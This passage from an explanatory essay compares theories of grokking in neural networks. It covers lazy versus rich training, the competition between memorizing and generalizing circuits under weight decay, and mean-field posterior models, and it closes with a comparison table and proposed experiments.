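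Other researchers doubt that grokking is this kind of transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) describes a rival view that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid cooled too fast can get stuck in a disordered state and approach equilibrium very slowly. If networks behave this way, they may grok before they reach the settled distribution that Rubin and colleagues describe, and the reachability constraint would fail. The paper argues that delayed generalization and a sharp internal change are not enough to identify the type of transition, so researchers have to compare systems of different sizes.

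### Leaving lazy training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue that the delay in grokking occurs because a network first fits its data with its initial features and only later learns features that suit the task. The first phase is lazy training, in which the features hardly change, as in the tangent kernel theory. The second is rich training, in which the network learns new features.

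The scale of the network's output, α, controls how lazy training is. Suppose

score = α × (w² − 1) × softness

and w starts at 1. To give a fully soft mango a score of 1, w has to rise by 41 percent if α is 1, but by only 0.5 percent if α is 100. With a large α, a network can fit its data before its weights have moved far enough to change its features.

Kumar and colleagues studied a target equal to half the square of the input's component along one direction in D dimensions. A lazy network, which keeps its initial features, needs a number of examples proportional to D², while a network that learns features needs a number proportional to D. If D is 100, the lazy network needs around 5,000 examples in one version of their model, and the feature-learning network needs on the order of 100. Grokking is possible between these numbers. With less data the network never generalizes, and with much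 more it generalizes even while lazy, so there is no delay.

In their experiments, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it could eliminate grokking. In the limit of infinite α, the network never learns features and its final performance is poor. Changing α alone also made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. This is strong evidence that the rate of feature learning affects the delay. The theory also meets the order constraint, because the network's weights align with the target as the test loss falls.

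### The cost of memorizing

Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a competition between two circuits. A memorizing circuit forms quickly, and a generalizing circuit forms more slowly but is more efficient, so weight decay eventually favors the generalizing one. Kumar and colleagues describe this account as covering networks trained with weight decay and cross-entropy loss.

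Suppose memorizing adds 0.1 to the total of squared weights for each example, and a general rule adds 50 however many examples there are. With 200 examples, memorizing adds 20, which is less than the rule adds. With 1,000 examples it adds 100, which is more. Training in this case favors the rule only when there are more than 500 examples. The account therefore explains why the amount of data matters, and it predicts that generalization comes when the slower circuit has formed and weight decay has had time to act. According to Rubin and colleagues, Varma's group also used it to define "semi-grokking", in which a network generalizes only partly, and "ungrokking", in which it loses the ability to generalize.

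Later work describes the role of weight decay more precisely. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) divides training with small weight decay into two stages. The network first fits the data, then its weights shrink while the fit stays nearly perfect. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that in the second stage the weights move in the direction that shrinks them fastest without raising the training loss. As in the mango network, weaker weight decay delays generalization.

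However, Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a small network that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay, and the total size of its weights increased during training. They correctly conclude that weight decay cannot explain grokking in general. Their result does not refute Varma's account, though, because that account does not cover networks trained with squared error and no weight decay. Kumar and colleagues also have a good explanation for the earlier finding that large starting weights go with grokking. They argue that large weights make training lazy.

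The two accounts might describe parts of the same process. In a network with weight decay, lazy training could explain why memorizing comes first, and the smaller weight penalty on a general rule could explain why that rule later replaces the memorized solution. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal connection between weight size and delayed generalization as still unclear.

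### Nine neurons out of 512

A more recent posterior account, *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025), predicts how much data a network needs before it learns any features. They studied networks with 512 hidden neurons and 35 inputs, each 1 or −1. The target was the product of four inputs, and the other 31 were irrelevant. Knowing three of the four gives no information about the target, because the fourth can still flip its sign.

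The sufficiency constraint is especially strict for this task because at least one neuron must respond to all four relevant inputs. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden neurons, and a sum of functions that each ignore at least one of those inputs cannot equal the product of all four. After Langevin training on enough data, Göring and colleagues found that 9 of the 512 neurons were strongly correlated with the target, and these had large weights on the four relevant inputs. The neurons had not specialized with 100 training examples, but some had with 1,000, so the critical amount of data was between the two.

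Their simplest theory replaces the influence of all the other neurons on each neuron with an average, called a mean field. It predicted roughly when feature learning would begin but greatly underestimated how much the network would improve afterwards. The approximation caused this error, since the theory described the same posterior that the Langevin training sampled from.

Göring and colleagues looked to the dynamics of training for what was missing. A neuron that starts out better aligned with the target gets larger updates, which align it further. As it improves, the error shrinks, so the other neurons get a weaker signal. To imitate the result without following training step by step, they gave each input its own adjustable variance in the prior, shared by all the neurons. Inputs that help predict the target can then have large weights, while weight decay keeps the other weights small.

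The revised theory closely matched the test errors of the trained networks for different amounts of data and noise. It also predicts that the critical noise variance does not shrink as irrelevant inputs are added, whereas in the simple theory it falls as 1/√d, a factor of about 6 for 35 inputs, ignoring constants. Evidence about the algorithm thus led to a better theory of the posterior, much as Love recommends. But the adjustable variances are part of the approximation. The networks had the same prior variance for every input, so the close match does not show that they had learned a new prior.

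### Where the explanations agree and compete

| Account | When generalization comes | Data needed | What forms inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | No prediction in training steps | Enough for u to reach about 30.2 in one model | Some neurons align with the target, then all of them |
| Kumar and colleagues | When lazy training ends, which is later if α is larger | Between about D and D² examples for a quadratic target | Weights that align with the target direction |
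| Varma and colleagues | After a slower circuit forms and weight decay favors it | Enough to make memorizing cost more than a general rule | A memorizing circuit, then a generalizing one |
| Göring and colleagues | No prediction in training steps | Between 100 and 1,000 examples for the product of four inputs | Strong alignment in 9 of 512 neurons |

Rubin, Kumar, Göring and their colleagues agree that a network with fixed random features needs more data than one that learns features. Rubin's and Kumar's groups also agree about the effect of width, though they measure different things. In Rubin's theory a wider network needs more data, and in Kumar's a wider network is usually lazier, which delays generalization.

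The posterior theories of Rubin's and Göring's groups do not describe how learning unfolds over time, and Göring and colleagues say that connecting their theory to the path of training remains an open problem.

Kumar's theory does not specify how many neurons contribute to the output. In the polynomial model, the output depends on the hidden weights only through two averages over all the neurons. If 9 of 512 neurons each contributed 57 units to the main average and the rest contributed nothing, the average would be about 1, the same as if every neuron contributed 1 unit. The two networks would compute the same function if the other average also matched. An account of their representations could distinguish them, but neither the function nor Kumar's theory could.

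The accounts conflict most directly over what grokking requires. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay, which contradicts any account in which weight decay is necessary. Göring's two theories also conflict, because they predict different test errors for the same network and data. Both are theories of the posterior, so a difference in level cannot explain the conflict.

Researchers can test the representation account directly on modular addition, because they can look for the network's waves at every stage of training. If the waves appeared only after test accuracy had risen, they could not have caused the rise.

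An experiment could also test Rubin's and Kumar's accounts together. Researchers could use Langevin training with enough data to pass the phase transition, starting some runs from ordinary weights and others from much larger ones. Kumar's account predicts that the runs with larger starting weights will generalize later. Rubin's predicts that all the runs will eventually have the same distribution of functions, because the starting weights do not affect the posterior. Both predictions could be correct. If the two groups settled permanently into different distributions, Rubin's account would be wrong about these networks. If they still differed when the researchers ran out of time, the posterior might be correct in the long run, but it would not describe the networks actually trained.
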